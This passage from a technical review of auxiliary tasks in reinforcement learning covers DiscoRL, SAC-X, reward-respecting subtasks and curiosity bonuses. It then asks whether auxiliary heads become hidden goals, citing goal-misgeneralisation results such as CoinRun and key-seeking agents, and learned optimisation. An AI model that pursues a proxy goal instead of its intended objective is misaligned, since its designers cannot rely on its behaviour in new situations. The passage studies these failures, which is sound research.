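where f̄ₖ is a running average of the feature's magnitude and wₖₐ is the weight that the main head gives it when estimating the value of action a. A question's score is the sum over the features it trains. For example, a feature with an average magnitude of 0.8 and weights of 0.5, −0.2, 0.1 and 0 for four actions has a score of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. In the grid worlds, the agent had five questions and replaced the lowest-scoring one every 500 steps, resetting the weights into and out of its features.

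The researchers checked the score in a four-room grid. Subgoals in the hallways between rooms sped up learning and scored highly, while subgoals in corners slowed early learning and scored much lower. When the researchers used all 39 open cells as subgoals at once, cells in the two rooms nearest the goal scored highest. In separate runs, five subgoals from either of these rooms sped up learning. All these agents had roughly the same number of parameters, so the auxiliary questions could help the main task even though they took capacity away from it.

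The full method learned faster than an agent without auxiliary tasks in a four-room grid, a larger maze and a pinball game where the agent steers a ball around obstacles. It also beat an agent with the same number of fixed, random subgoals. Replacing questions at random did worse than keeping them fixed, so the benefit came from the scoring and not just from trying more questions. The surviving subgoals were mostly near the goal in the grids, and concentrated in the middle in pinball, on the way to the goal.

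The score measures how heavily the main head currently relies on a feature, which is only a rough guide to usefulness. A feature that always equals 1 and has a weight of 2 for each of four actions would score 8, even though it raises every action's value equally and so can't change which action is best. A question whose features mattered early in training but later became redundant would score poorly. All three test environments were also small enough for random subgoals to include some good ones.

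For larger environments, Rafiee and colleagues proposed questions about the network's own features. The agent takes a high-scoring feature trained by the main task and learns how quickly it could bring that feature to its maximum. These questions improved learning in all three environments, but not during the first few episodes. The researchers suspect the features were still too arbitrary then to be good targets.

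### Auxiliary labels for image classifiers

In *Generating Auxiliary Tasks with Reinforcement Learning*, Goldfeder, So and Lipson (2025) use reinforcement learning to generate the auxiliary task. A policy assigns an extra label to each image in a batch, and a classifier learns to predict both the true class and the extra label. The policy's reward is higher when the classifier's main-task loss on another batch is lower, and an additional term discourages the policy from using only a few of the labels.

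On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs grouped here into 20 broad classes, the classifier's accuracy was 71.9% without an auxiliary task and 76.2% with labels generated by reinforcement learning. An earlier method, which generates labels by differentiating through the classifier's training, reached 76.0%, and the dataset's finer human labels gave 75.5%. The generated labels clearly helped, but the differences between the three kinds of label are small. All the tests used image classification, where labels have no time horizon and the classifier's output doesn't affect its next input, so the results don't show whether the method could find good cumulants for an agent.

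### Learning the update rule as well

The agents described above learn what to predict, but the designer still sets the learning rule, in which a prediction's target is its cumulant plus the discounted next prediction. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) let a neural network learn the rule too. Their agent outputs action probabilities π and a list y of 30 numbers, which form a probability distribution but have no predefined meaning.

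A recurrent network called Learned Policy Gradient, or LPG, sets the targets. It works backwards through the agent's last 20 steps. For each step, its input includes the reward, the probability of the action taken, and y for both the current and the next state. It outputs a number π̂ and a target list ŷ, and the agent then changes its parameters in the direction

E[ π̂ ∇log π(a|s) − α_y ∇KL(y ‖ ŷ) ]

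The first term makes the action more probable if π̂ is positive and less probable if it is negative. The second moves y towards ŷ by reducing the KL divergence, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. Many agents in different environments learn by the same rule, and a meta-gradient adjusts the rule to increase their returns.

LPG computes π̂ partly from y, so the predictions affect the policy directly during training as well as through the features. Because the rule starts out random, the predictions become useful only once it has learned both to give them consistent targets and to use them to adjust the policy.

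After training on 15 kinds of toy environment, LPG had learned to make predictions similar to a value function. Some entries of y were large near rewards, and these large values spread to neighbouring states. A small network could recover the true values from y almost as accurately as from an ordinary value estimate, and could also recover values for shorter horizons. When the researchers replaced y with an ordinary value estimate, the learned rule did much worse. But that estimate was a single number, so the comparison doesn't show how much of y's benefit came from its discovered meaning and how much from its having more room for information. LPG-trained agents exceeded human scores in 14 Atari games, although the rule still performed worse than standard algorithms overall.

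### DiscoRL

Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe a much larger version of this approach in *disco rl*, the web page for their *Nature* paper. Their agents have a policy and make additional predictions with no meaning fixed in advance. According to Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, the system also makes value predictions, which have a fixed meaning.

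*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) explains how the released rule works. A meta-network takes an agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input. It outputs the action probabilities the agent should have had and the predictions it should have made, including a list of 600 numbers. Training moves the agent's outputs towards these targets. During discovery, hundreds of agents learned in parallel from one shared meta-network, and the meta-gradient adjusted the meta-network to improve their later performance. Discovering the most broadly trained rule took 2,048 specialised processor cores 60 hours. After discovery, the meta-network stays fixed, and new agents learn from it in environments it may never have encountered.

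The first rule, Disco57, was discovered on the 57 standard Atari games. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that it scored 13.86 on those games, higher than earlier hand-designed rules. This score is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, normally on a scale where 1 is human level. New agents had to learn the games from scratch, but the rule they used had been discovered on the same games.

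Tests in other environments give better evidence that DiscoRL is a general learning rule. Oh and colleagues tested Disco57 on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and on the 3D tasks of DMLab-30. They then added both sets to the discovery environments to produce Disco103, and tested the two rules on Crafter, NetHack and the puzzle game Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL matched or exceeded the best existing methods on several benchmarks and improved as the discovery environments became more numerous and varied.

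Gaspard tested Disco103 under very different conditions, with small networks and only 4 million steps of experience. The Atari agents received the contents of the game's memory instead of images. The scores are averages over five agents.

| Task | Untrained rule | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 220 | 297 |
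| Q\*bert | 161 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 was ahead of DQN on two of the six tasks, and its lead on Seaquest was small compared with the variation between agents. On Breakout it was hardly better than a meta-network with random weights. A rule discovered with large image-based agents and much longer training can therefore lose its advantage in a small setting.

### What DiscoRL's predictions encode and where they go

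Oh and colleagues found that the discovered predictions carry information about events moderately far ahead, including large rewards and the policy's future entropy. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. An ordinary value function for reward doesn't predict this aspect of the agent's future behaviour.

These predictions feed into the policy's update, because the meta-network takes them as input when it sets the target action probabilities, as LPG did with y. In the agents of Veeriah and colleagues, by contrast, a prediction can affect the policy only by changing the features. DiscoRL's predictions therefore work more like a critic than like scaffolding in the strict sense. A critic helps train the policy, and the agent no longer needs it after training.

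Luo and Li provide some evidence that the prediction head can matter even when it predicts little. They used Disco103 to train agents alongside other learning agents, and report that the output of the 600-number head stayed close to maximum entropy, which means it was nearly the same in every situation. They still found that the head helped prevent the policy from collapsing. However, they report an entropy of 8.485, and the entropy of a single distribution over 600 outcomes can't exceed ln 600, or about 6.40, so the figure must cover more than one distribution or measure something else.

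### Selected for reward

All the agents in this section kept or changed their predictions during training according to how those predictions affected the main task. Training therefore produced the cumulants as means to reward, but whether a trained agent pursues them depends on how they are connected to the policy.

Meta-gradients can produce either subsidiary goals or scaffolding. Veeriah and colleagues mention work from 2018 in which Zheng, Oh and Singh used meta-gradients to learn an additional reward. The policy learned to maximise the sum of this reward and the real one, so the additional reward was a subsidiary goal, even though the meta-gradient had shaped it only to increase real reward. Meta-gradients shaped Veeriah and colleagues' own cumulants in a similar way, but the cumulants never entered the policy's objective, so they were scaffolding. Rafiee and colleagues' subgoals were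 also scaffolding. If their agent goes through a hallway, it does so because the hallway is on the way to the goal, not because it was trained to prefer hallways.

DiscoRL is harder to classify because its meta-network could use a prediction in either way. It might use a forecast of large rewards as a critic would, to train the policy to choose actions that lead to them, in which case the policy would be learning to pursue the main reward. But the meta-network could also learn to favour a predicted event for its own sake. Suppose that, during discovery, states with high future entropy often led to rewards that the agent had not yet found, and the rule came to add 0.3 times the predicted entropy to each action's score. In a new environment, one action earns a reward of 1 and leads to no entropy, while another earns 0.8 and leads to an entropy of 1. The rule would score the second action higher,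 at 1.1 to 1, and the new agent would learn to seek entropy even though this reduced its reward.

This example is hypothetical, and the published findings about what the predictions encode don't show that DiscoRL's rule does this. But selection for reward would not rule it out, because it happened in the discovery environments and the meta-network no longer changes. A question network like the one Veeriah and colleagues used keeps learning on the agent's own task, so a cumulant that stops helping there can still change.

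## Scheduled Auxiliary Control: auxiliary heads that choose actions

UNREAL's control heads learned how to change the screen, but the agent never used them to choose actions. *Learning by Playing* (Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues, 2018) introduced Scheduled Auxiliary Control, or SAC-X, which lets auxiliary heads act in tasks where random movement almost never earns a reward. To stack one block on another, for example, a robot arm has to grasp the first block, lift it, set it down on the second and let go. An arm moving at random will hardly ever do all of this, but it will sometimes touch a block, and once it can do that reliably, it can learn to push the block. SAC-X makes each of these smaller events a cumulant with its own policy, and lets that policy control the arm for a while.

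### How the policies share one arm

The stacking experiments used 13 auxiliary cumulants. One rewarded touching something, another rewarded touching nothing, and two rewarded moving a block, one for each block. The other nine concerned the blocks' relative positions, such as whether they were within 10 centimetres of each other. Each cumulant and the stacking reward had its own policy head and value head. The policy heads shared one set of lower layers, and the value heads shared another.

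An episode lasts 360 steps, or 18 seconds. A scheduler chooses one policy for the first half and one for the second. The agent records all 14 rewards on every step, so an attempt to move a block also provides data about stacking. Because each head learns mostly from other policies' actions, the value heads use an off-policy method called Retrace. It weights later steps by the usual off-policy probability ratio but caps each weight at 1. For example, if the stacking policy was three times as likely as the acting policy to take an action, the weight is 1 instead of 3. The cap keeps a few unusual steps from dominating the update.

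Each policy also trains from the states in which other policies leave the arm. For example, a policy for moving a block leaves the hand close to the block, which makes lifting much easier to discover.

Riedmiller and colleagues tried two schedulers. SAC-U chooses policies at random with equal probability. SAC-Q keeps a table of the average main-task return that followed each choice over the last 50 episodes, and chooses policy i with probability

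P(i) = exp(Q(i)/η) / Σⱼ exp(Q(j)/η)

where Q(i) is the table entry and the temperature η sets how strongly the scheduler favours high entries. Suppose there are only two policies, and stacking returns have averaged 2 after moving a block and 1 after touching one. With η = 1, the scheduler chooses the moving policy 73% of the time, and with η = 0.5 it does so 88% of the time. The table takes earlier choices in the episode into account, but not where the blocks are.

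While the moving policy has control, the agent moves the block because the policy maximises that movement, so the cumulant is a subsidiary goal. The designers chose this goal. The scheduler decides when the moving policy controls the arm, and its control ends after 180 steps whether or not it has succeeded. The stacking policy trains only on the stacking reward. After training, it can run alone, and the auxiliary cumulants then affect behaviour only through the features and data that helped form it.

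### Stacking, tidying and a real arm

In simulation, 36 copies of the arm gathered experience in parallel. SAC-U learned to stack reliably in all five runs after about 5,000 episodes per copy, or 900 hours of simulated movement in total. SAC-Q was faster and ended slightly better. It also learned to stack from camera images, though more slowly. DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous control, never learned the task. Another comparison agent had all the auxiliary heads but always followed its main policy. It stacked the blocks occasionally in the first half of training and learned the task late and unreliably.

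The learned schedule mattered more as the tasks became harder. Its advantage was clearer when the arm had to place a banana-shaped object on a block, perhaps because that takes fine adjustment and the scheduler gave the main policy more practice. In the hardest task, the arm had to put two blocks into a lidded box and earned the reward only when both were inside. This task used 15 auxiliary cumulants and four main rewards, including rewards for opening the box and for putting in each block. Only SAC-Q learned to put both blocks in the box. SAC-U learned to put in one, and the baselines failed. With 19 policies, a random schedule gives each only about 5% of the time. In the stacking task, SAC-Q spent less time on goals that did not help, such as moving the lower block.

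A single real arm learned to lift a block in about 1,200 episodes, or ten hours, and then succeeded in all of about 50 test trials. It also learned to bring the block to a given place, sometimes by dragging it with one finger. These tests were easier than the simulated ones because the researchers replaced nine joint commands with four, which moved the hand and the fingers, and made the rewards less sparse. The lifting reward grew with the block's height, and an auxiliary reward grew as the hand approached the block. The results therefore show that SAC-X can learn fast enough for real hardware, but they are weaker evidence that it can find rare rewards there.

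Someone also has to write the auxiliary rewards. *What, not how* (2020), which applies SAC-X to an insertion task, notes that the method assumes the agent can evaluate every auxiliary reward for any state and action.

### Exploration or shared features

The auxiliary policies could have helped by bringing the arm to situations where stacking was possible, or by training useful shared features. Comparing SAC-X with the agent that always followed its main policy partly separates these explanations. That agent had the same heads and shared layers but learned much more slowly and less reliably, so much of the gain came from letting the auxiliary policies act.

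But that agent eventually learned to stack, while DDPG never did. Riedmiller and colleagues suggest that the shared layers biased the agent's behaviour towards touching and lifting the block. If so, the auxiliary heads changed what the agent did without choosing any actions, much as a heavily weighted pixel-control loss might draw an agent towards changing pixels. The comparison with DDPG can't confirm this explanation, because DDPG also used a different learning algorithm.

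None of the experiments gave each task its own network while keeping the scheduler and the shared data, so they don't show how much sharing features adds once the auxiliary policies can act. The gap between SAC-X and the agent without scheduling isn't due to exploration alone. If the policy for moving a block never acts, its heads are trained on few examples of a block moving, so they provide less useful training signal to the shared layers.

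### One policy for many rewards

A later experiment separates the two effects more cleanly, although on different tasks. In *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026) train one policy that receives a description of the reward as an extra input. Rewards for simulated robots often combine several terms, such as speed and energy use. The agent acts only for the main reward but stores the terms separately, so it can later recompute the reward with other weights. For example, a step that scores 0.8 for speed and −0.3 for energy has a reward of 0.5. Halving the weight on speed and doubling the weight on energy changes that reward to 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. About half of the training samples use such altered rewards, or the rewards of related tasks, with the extra input describing the reward used.

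The researchers compared four ways of training on four tasks with a simulated dog. The baseline used only the main task's data and reward. Performance improved when they added the other tasks' rewards to the same data, and also when they added data from agents trained on the other three tasks but kept only the main reward. Adding both worked best. The extra data and the extra rewards therefore each helped on their own, at least on tasks where reward is frequent.

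Acting on the other rewards did not help here as it had in SAC-X. Across 18 tasks, agents that also explored under alternative rewards did worse on the main task than agents that acted only for the main reward, though still slightly better than ordinary training. One likely reason is that the main policy could already find reward, so time spent on other goals was partly wasted. The exploring agents also drew a new reward on every step, whereas SAC-X follows each goal for 180 steps. An agent that changes its goal every step may never make much progress toward any of them, so this experiment does not closely test SAC-X's scheduling.

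Across 23 tasks, training on alternative rewards improved final performance by about 10%. It gave no benefit when the value network was small, and performance fell when the researchers removed the input that identified the reward. Without that input, the network has to fit conflicting values with a single output. Giving each reward its own head worked about as well as using the input.

Nauman and colleagues also measured how much each alternative reward contributed on eight humanoid tasks. The effects ranged from a 5% loss to a 10% gain. Rewards whose gradients conflicted more often with the main task's tended to help more, with a correlation of 0.51. This suggests that Du and colleagues' rule, which blocks an auxiliary gradient whenever it conflicts with the main one, could discard some of the most informative signals. The correlation doesn't show that conflict itself is useful.

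During training, the alternative rewards only support learning and are never used to choose actions. Afterwards, a user can make one of them the agent's goal by changing the input, and the agent pursues that goal until the user changes the input again. Similarly, the light-seeking demon in Horde began to pursue light when its designers gave it control of the robot. On three simulated robots, the average score on alternative rewards was 0.58, compared with 0.26 for an ordinary agent, but scores were lower for behaviours further from the main task. Forward–backward agents such as BFM-Zero, from 2025, also take their goal as an input. They did much worse than the reward-conditioned agent in a comparison limited to 500,000 steps, although they normally learn from far larger datasets.

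### Subtasks that respect the reward

In SAC-X, the main reward influences which auxiliary policy is in control, but not which actions that policy takes. A policy trained to move blocks isn't penalized for knocking over a finished stack. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) proposes auxiliary goals that take the main reward into account throughout.

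Solving one of their subtasks produces an option, which is a policy with a rule for when to stop. The agent then learns a model of the option that predicts how much reward it will collect and what the features will be when it stops. A planner can use this model to treat the option as one long action.

The subtask for feature i rewards the agent for stopping where that feature is high. Let V(s) be the main task's value estimate, a weighted sum of features in which feature xᵢ has weight wᵢ. The option maximises the expected value of

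R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᴷ⁻¹R_K + γᴷ⁻¹zᵢ(S_K)

where K is the step on which it stops and

zᵢ(s) = V(s) + (bᵢ − wᵢ)xᵢ(s)

The cumulant is the main reward. The stopping value zᵢ is the ordinary value estimate plus a bonus for the feature. The bonus weight bᵢ is one of the highest values that wᵢ takes over time, so the option prepares the agent for times when the feature is valuable. This preparation is useful only if wᵢ changes.

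Suppose a robot can reach a doorway in three steps across a wet floor, where the first two steps cost 1 each, or in five steps by a dry route that costs nothing. The discount is 0.9. The only active feature at the doorway is one that marks it, with a current weight of 0.3 and a bonus weight of 1. Stopping there is therefore worth 0.3 + 0.7 = 1. A subtask that ignores reward and counts −1 per step prefers the wet floor, but the reward-respecting subtask prefers the dry route:

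| Route | −1 per step, reward ignored | Main reward, bonus weight 1 | Main reward, bonus weight 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet floor, three steps | −2.71 | −1.09 | 14.30 |
| Dry, five steps | −4.10 | 0.66 | 13.12 |

In the last column, the bonus is large enough to make the shortcut worthwhile despite the reward it loses. The preference switches at a bonus weight of about 12.3, so the main reward guides the option only if the bonus isn't too large.

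Sutton and colleagues tested a similar case in two rooms joined by a hallway, with a penalty area on the shortest path. With a bonus weight of 1, the learned reward-respecting option went around the penalties, and planning with it was much faster than planning with single actions. An option that took the shortest path made planning slower than having no option. With a bonus weight of 100, the reward-respecting option also went through the penalties. A weight of 10 gave intermediate behaviour but still sped up planning.

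They then used an environment with four rooms, where a third of all moves went in an unintended direction. Planning was fastest with reward-respecting options for the four hallways, followed by shortest-path options and then eigenoptions, which follow patterns derived from the graph Laplacian, as in the work on proto-value functions. Option-critic options were slowest. Planning with single actions ended with a slightly higher value estimate than any of them. But the estimate was the planner's own, and for many methods it rose above the highest achievable value, so small final differences mean little.

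An option stops when its stopping value is at least as high as the estimated value of continuing. The bonus affects how the option behaves but not whether the planner uses it, because the option's model predicts only main reward and features. When the researchers measured actual returns, the agent also chose again in every state, following an option's policy only where the model predicted that option was best for the main task. Pursuing the feature was therefore secondary to the main task and could be interrupted at any step.

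This arrangement depends on the agent having already learned something about reward. If it has never found any, every wᵢ may still be 0, and a bonus weight taken from past values is 0 too. In the two-room test, Sutton and colleagues avoided this by setting the bonus weight by hand while all the value estimates were still 0. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) makes a similar objection to methods that ground options in reward. Its agent, Wayfarer, instead derives each option's reward from a learned representation, so options can form before the agent has found any informative task reward. The task reward trains a main network that values the options and chooses among them. Wayfarer can therefore start learning options earlier, but they may follow low-reward routes like the one across the wet floor.

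### OaK: features that generate subtasks

Sutton and colleagues chose the hallways themselves. OaK, short for "options and knowledge", is a proposal Sutton presented in talks in 2025 for an agent that would choose its own subtasks. In the abstract of his NeurIPS talk, *The Oak Architecture*, the agent constructs a feature, sets a subtask of attaining it, learns an option that solves the subtask, learns a model of the option, and plans with the model. All five steps are meant to run continually.

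The last step is supposed to feed back into the first. If planning often uses the option for reaching a doorway, the doorway feature has proved useful, and the agent can keep it and build new features from it. The new features define further subtasks, and the options for those subtasks bring the agent into situations that may require more features. Sutton argued in a 2026 lecture, reported by The Tech (2026), that an agent has to become more complex in this way while it runs, because the world is too large for designers to supply the abstractions in advance.

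In their 2022 experiments, Sutton and colleagues built only part of this loop. They ran the steps from subtask to plan one at a time, in small grids where every cell had its own fixed feature. They did not run the steps simultaneously or use the results of planning to decide which features to keep, and left both to future work. Sutton has acknowledged that he has no specific proposal yet for generating new features, and that the design needs deep networks that can keep learning reliably. In July 2026 he and Khurram Javed left Keen Technologies to start Oak Lab. According to Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, the lab aims to build an agent that learns in real time on about 20 watts.

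On the podcast TalkRL, Jake Beck objected that Sutton warns against building structure into agents but then specifies a great deal of it. Beck would rather have the learning algorithms themselves be learned, as DiscoRL does. His criticism of the five fixed steps is fair, but DiscoRL doesn't yet offer an alternative to them, because its learned rule trains policies and predictions without producing options to plan with.

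### Paying the agent for prediction errors

An agent can also receive a bonus for how wrong one of its prediction heads is. Training then maximises

R + βe

where e is the head's squared error on the latest step and β sets the size of the bonus. The agent is drawn to whatever it can't yet predict, which can lead it to new places when the main reward is rare. This differs from pursuing the thing the head predicts. If the head predicts collisions, the bonus pays for surprising collisions and for surprising escapes alike, and pays nothing for a collision that the head foresaw.

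Suppose a robot can earn a main reward of 0.2 per step by working, or it can watch one of two lamps. The first lamp is on or off at random with equal probability. The best prediction is always 0.5, so the squared error stays at 0.25. With β = 1, watching this lamp always gives more reward than working. The second lamp follows a fixed pattern. Its error also starts at 0.25 but falls to zero as the head learns the pattern, after which working gives more reward.

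Rewarding the agent for learning progress, meaning the fall in error, avoids the trap. The random lamp gives no reward because its error never falls. The patterned lamp gives a reward of 0.1 when its error drops from 0.25 to 0.15, and none once the head has learned the pattern. But the agent has to measure a change in error, and with noisy observations it may need many visits to tell real progress from chance.

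Sutton and colleagues note that curiosity-based subtasks can be written as GVFs, just like their own subtasks, so a designer could give curiosity a separate option. Riedmiller and colleagues preferred cumulants that measure physical events over internal measures such as learning progress. Physical cumulants are easier to interpret, but someone has to choose them. With a prediction-error bonus, the designer chooses only the formula, and what the agent has already learned determines which situations earn a reward.

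When the bonus is part of the reward, it influences every action, in proportion to β, for as long as the error lasts, rather than taking control for a set period. Unlike SAC-X, this approach has no separate policy trained on the main reward alone, so switching heads can't remove the bonus. If the errors fade, further training can bring the policy back to the main reward. For the robot watching the random lamp, the errors don't fade, so someone would have to lower β first.

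## A small agent tested for whether its auxiliary head is a goal

In SAC-X, and in agents with a bonus for prediction errors, designers let the extra signals influence the choice of actions. UNREAL's control heads never choose actions, but training them might still have left the agent with a preference for changing pixels. A robot with a single feature is simple enough to work through by hand, and most of the obvious tests give the same result for it as for a robot that does pursue its auxiliary cumulant.

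### A robot with one feature

The robot moves one step left or right at a time, and it receives two numbers. The first, x₁, gives the position of its charger, positive for right and negative for left. The second, x₂, is 1 when a lamp is on and 0 when it is off. A step to the right earns a main reward of x₁ and a step to the left earns −x₁, so the robot should always head for the charger. Its shared network computes one feature,

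φ = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂

and the policy goes right when φ is positive and left otherwise. The lamp is always off in the main task's training data, so x₂ is 0 there and the main task has no effect on u₂. The robot starts with u = (1, 0), which already solves the main task.

The designers add a prediction head. When the lamp is on, stepping right sounds a chime and stepping left does not. The cumulant is 2 on a step that sounds the chime and 0 otherwise, and the continuation is 0. The target policy goes left or right with equal probability, so the correct prediction is 1 whenever the lamp is on. The head's weight stays at 1, so its output equals φ.

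At x = (0, 1) the head outputs 0, so its error is 1. One update with a step size of 0.5 raises u₂ by 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5 and leaves u₁ unchanged because x₁ is 0. The robot then meets a new state, (−0.4, 1), with the charger on the left and the lamp on. Before the update, φ would have been −0.4, and the robot would have gone left. Now φ is −0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1, so it goes right, away from the charger.

The robot's training never favoured sounding the chime over silence, although an observer would see the robot give up reward to sound it. The update made φ a more accurate prediction, and the policy happens to use φ to choose a direction. If u₁ had started at −1, so that positive values of φ meant left, the same update would have biased the robot to the left, away from the chime.

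### Four tests

A second robot has the same head, but its policy has separate weights, and the designers trained those weights on the main reward plus half the cumulant. This makes the chime a subsidiary goal for the second robot. At (−0.4, 1), a step to the right is worth −0.4 + 1 = 0.6 to this policy and a step to the left is worth 0.4, so this robot also goes right.

| Change | Robot with a biased feature | Robot pursuing the chime |
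|---|---|---|
| None | Right | Right |
| Delete the head | Right | Right |
| Retrain only the head on the reversed cumulant | Right | Right |
| Train from the start on the reversed cumulant | Left | Left |
| Swap which action sounds the chime, then train from the start | Right | Left |

Deleting the head doesn't change either policy because neither uses its output. Retraining the head alone on the reversed cumulant, which is −2 when the chime sounds, doesn't change them either. The correct prediction at (0, 1) becomes −1, and since φ is 0.5 there, the head can produce it by changing its own weight from 1 to −2. These two tests would detect a policy that uses the head's output, but not a preference that the policy has already learned.

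Training from the start on the reversed cumulant changes the first robot's behaviour. The error at (0, 1) is now −1, so the update makes u₂ equal to −0.5. At (−0.4, 1) the feature is −0.9, and the robot goes left. The second robot also goes left, because its value for a step to the right is now −1.4. The result shows that the auxiliary task affects behaviour, but not whether it does so through the features or through a goal, so it doesn't establish that the first robot used to seek the chime and now avoids it.

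For the last test, the designers restore the original cumulant but make the left step sound the chime. The random target policy still sounds it half the time, so the correct prediction is still 1 and training still makes u₂ equal to 0.5. The first robot therefore goes right, where there is now neither a charger nor a chime. For the second robot, a step to the left is worth 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 and a step to the right −0.4, so it switches to the left. The swap changes how the chime depends on the robot's actions but not the head's training target, so a bias in the features would not be expected to shift with the chime.

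### How an agent can learn about the swap

Training a large agent from the start takes a lot of compute, so a researcher might prefer to make the swap in an existing agent and continue training it. But further training with the lamp on also includes the main reward, which would teach the first robot to go left towards its charger and make it seem to have followed the chime. The researcher can tell these explanations apart with a control group that gets the same further training without the swap. The first robot would learn to go left in both groups, while the second would go left only in the group with the swap.

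A single switch could also be an accident of training. UNREAL's heads have a separate output for each action, so a swap would change their targets and might alter the features in hard-to-predict ways. An agent that pursues the cumulant should follow it each time the researchers move it.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) formalizes the reasoning behind the swap. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions came to have different effects. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. In the paper's main example, a mouse on ice chooses left or right and slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 for going left. If the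 cheese is instead on the left with probability 0.9, the two results are swapped, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left.

By this definition, most trained policies are not agents once their parameters stop changing, because they can't adapt to a swap. The system that adapts includes the training process. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. The last test of the two robots is therefore partly a test of what training rewards. A frozen policy can pass it only if the observation shows which action now has which effect.

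### Heads that changed how agents navigate

Auxiliary heads can change the behaviour of real agents considerably. *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Borisyuk, 2023) simulates a standard laboratory test in which a mouse must find a platform hidden under cloudy water. In most of the experiments, the only landmark was a small poster on one wall, and the agent got a reward of 1 for reaching the platform. Some agents had an auxiliary head that predicted which wall they were facing, which quarter of the pool they were in, or whether to turn left or right to face a given direction.

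The researchers trained a classifier to sort the agents' routes into five strategies. Even late in training, agents without an extra head often circled the pool until they ran into the platform. Agents with one of these heads almost entirely stopped circling and ended with better policies. But they learned more slowly at first, and more of them got stuck near where they started.

This comparison resembles the third test, because the researchers changed the auxiliary task before training and then observed different behaviour, but by itself it can't show whether the heads became goals. Scaffolding is the more natural explanation, because a head that identifies which quarter of the pool the agent is in can be right in any quarter, so its loss gives the agent no reason to prefer one. Liu and Borisyuk suggest that the heads helped by providing useful features early. They found that agents whose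 units responded strongly to direction tended to take more direct routes.

Some agents also had a real subsidiary goal, a bonus of 0.01 for each new part of the pool they visited in an episode. The bonus had nearly the opposite effect on learning. It almost eliminated stuck behaviour early on and was the only extra task that sped up early learning, but it didn't improve the final policy. A bonus rewards movement immediately, whereas better features help only after the policy has learned to use them.

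The helpful heads mostly classified the agent's present situation. Only one head made a long-range prediction, the number of steps left in the episode, and it had no significant effect on performance. The strategy results show that auxiliary losses can redirect behaviour, but they are therefore weaker evidence about value heads in particular.

### Pixel control and noisy scenes

Pixel control gives more reason for concern because its heads learn how to make their cumulant large. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, which raised the worry that a heavily weighted loss could draw agents to unpredictable scenes, also describes a possible example. A modified UNREAL agent playing Montezuma's Revenge reached the highest score it could, then spent the rest of the episode going back and forth between two rooms. The author interpreted this as the agent being "interested" in the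 large pixel changes from changing rooms. An agent with a novelty bonus wandered through the surrounding rooms instead.

Like the robot with its lamp on, the agent then had no more reward within reach, so main-task training gave it little guidance about what to do. Even a small bias in its features could have determined its actions. It could also have been repeating part of a route that had earned points earlier. The ordinary actor–critic agent never learned to score in this game, so it couldn't provide a comparison.

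The experimenters did not test what happens when going through a door changes the screen very little and some other harmless action changes it a lot. After further training in that setup, an agent pursuing pixel change should switch to the other action, while an agent repeating an old route should keep using the doors.

### Preferences that match no head

The possible goal is the cumulant, not the head itself, so an agent can still have that goal if its designers discard the head after training. The second robot still pursues the chime without its auxiliary head. A policy can even learn to pursue something that no head ever predicted.

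In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to open chests in a maze. Opening a chest used up one key and was the only way to earn reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

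Collecting keys was a good guide to reward during training, when keys were scarce, and an agent finds keys more often than it opens chests. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent remains capable in a new environment but appears to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. This is better evidence of a goal than the robot's right turn, because the keys' positions varied between mazes and the agent still went to them, which a bias towards one direction would not produce.

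Their best-known example is less clear in this respect. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ignored it and kept going right. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect it wherever it was placed.

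People sometimes discuss these results together with learned optimisation, which Hubinger and others described in 2019. In learned optimisation, training produces a network that runs its own search for good actions, and that search may optimise something other than the reward. Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralisation doesn't require such a search and that their experiments don't demonstrate one. The first robot's policy only checks the sign of a number, yet in an unfamiliar state it consistently acts against its reward.

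### When the critic and the policy disagree

The CoinRun agent was an actor–critic, so it had a value head that helped train its policy. The value head gave much higher values at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. Its values were highest just in front of the end wall, where the coin had been during training.

Langosco and colleagues then let the agent pass through the wall. A policy that pursued what the critic valued most should have stopped at the wall, or returned to it after going through. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went through and continued to the right. The critic's estimates were therefore a poor guide to what the policy would do in a new situation, even though the policy had been trained with them. An auxiliary head that was never used to train the policy should be an even less reliable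 guide.

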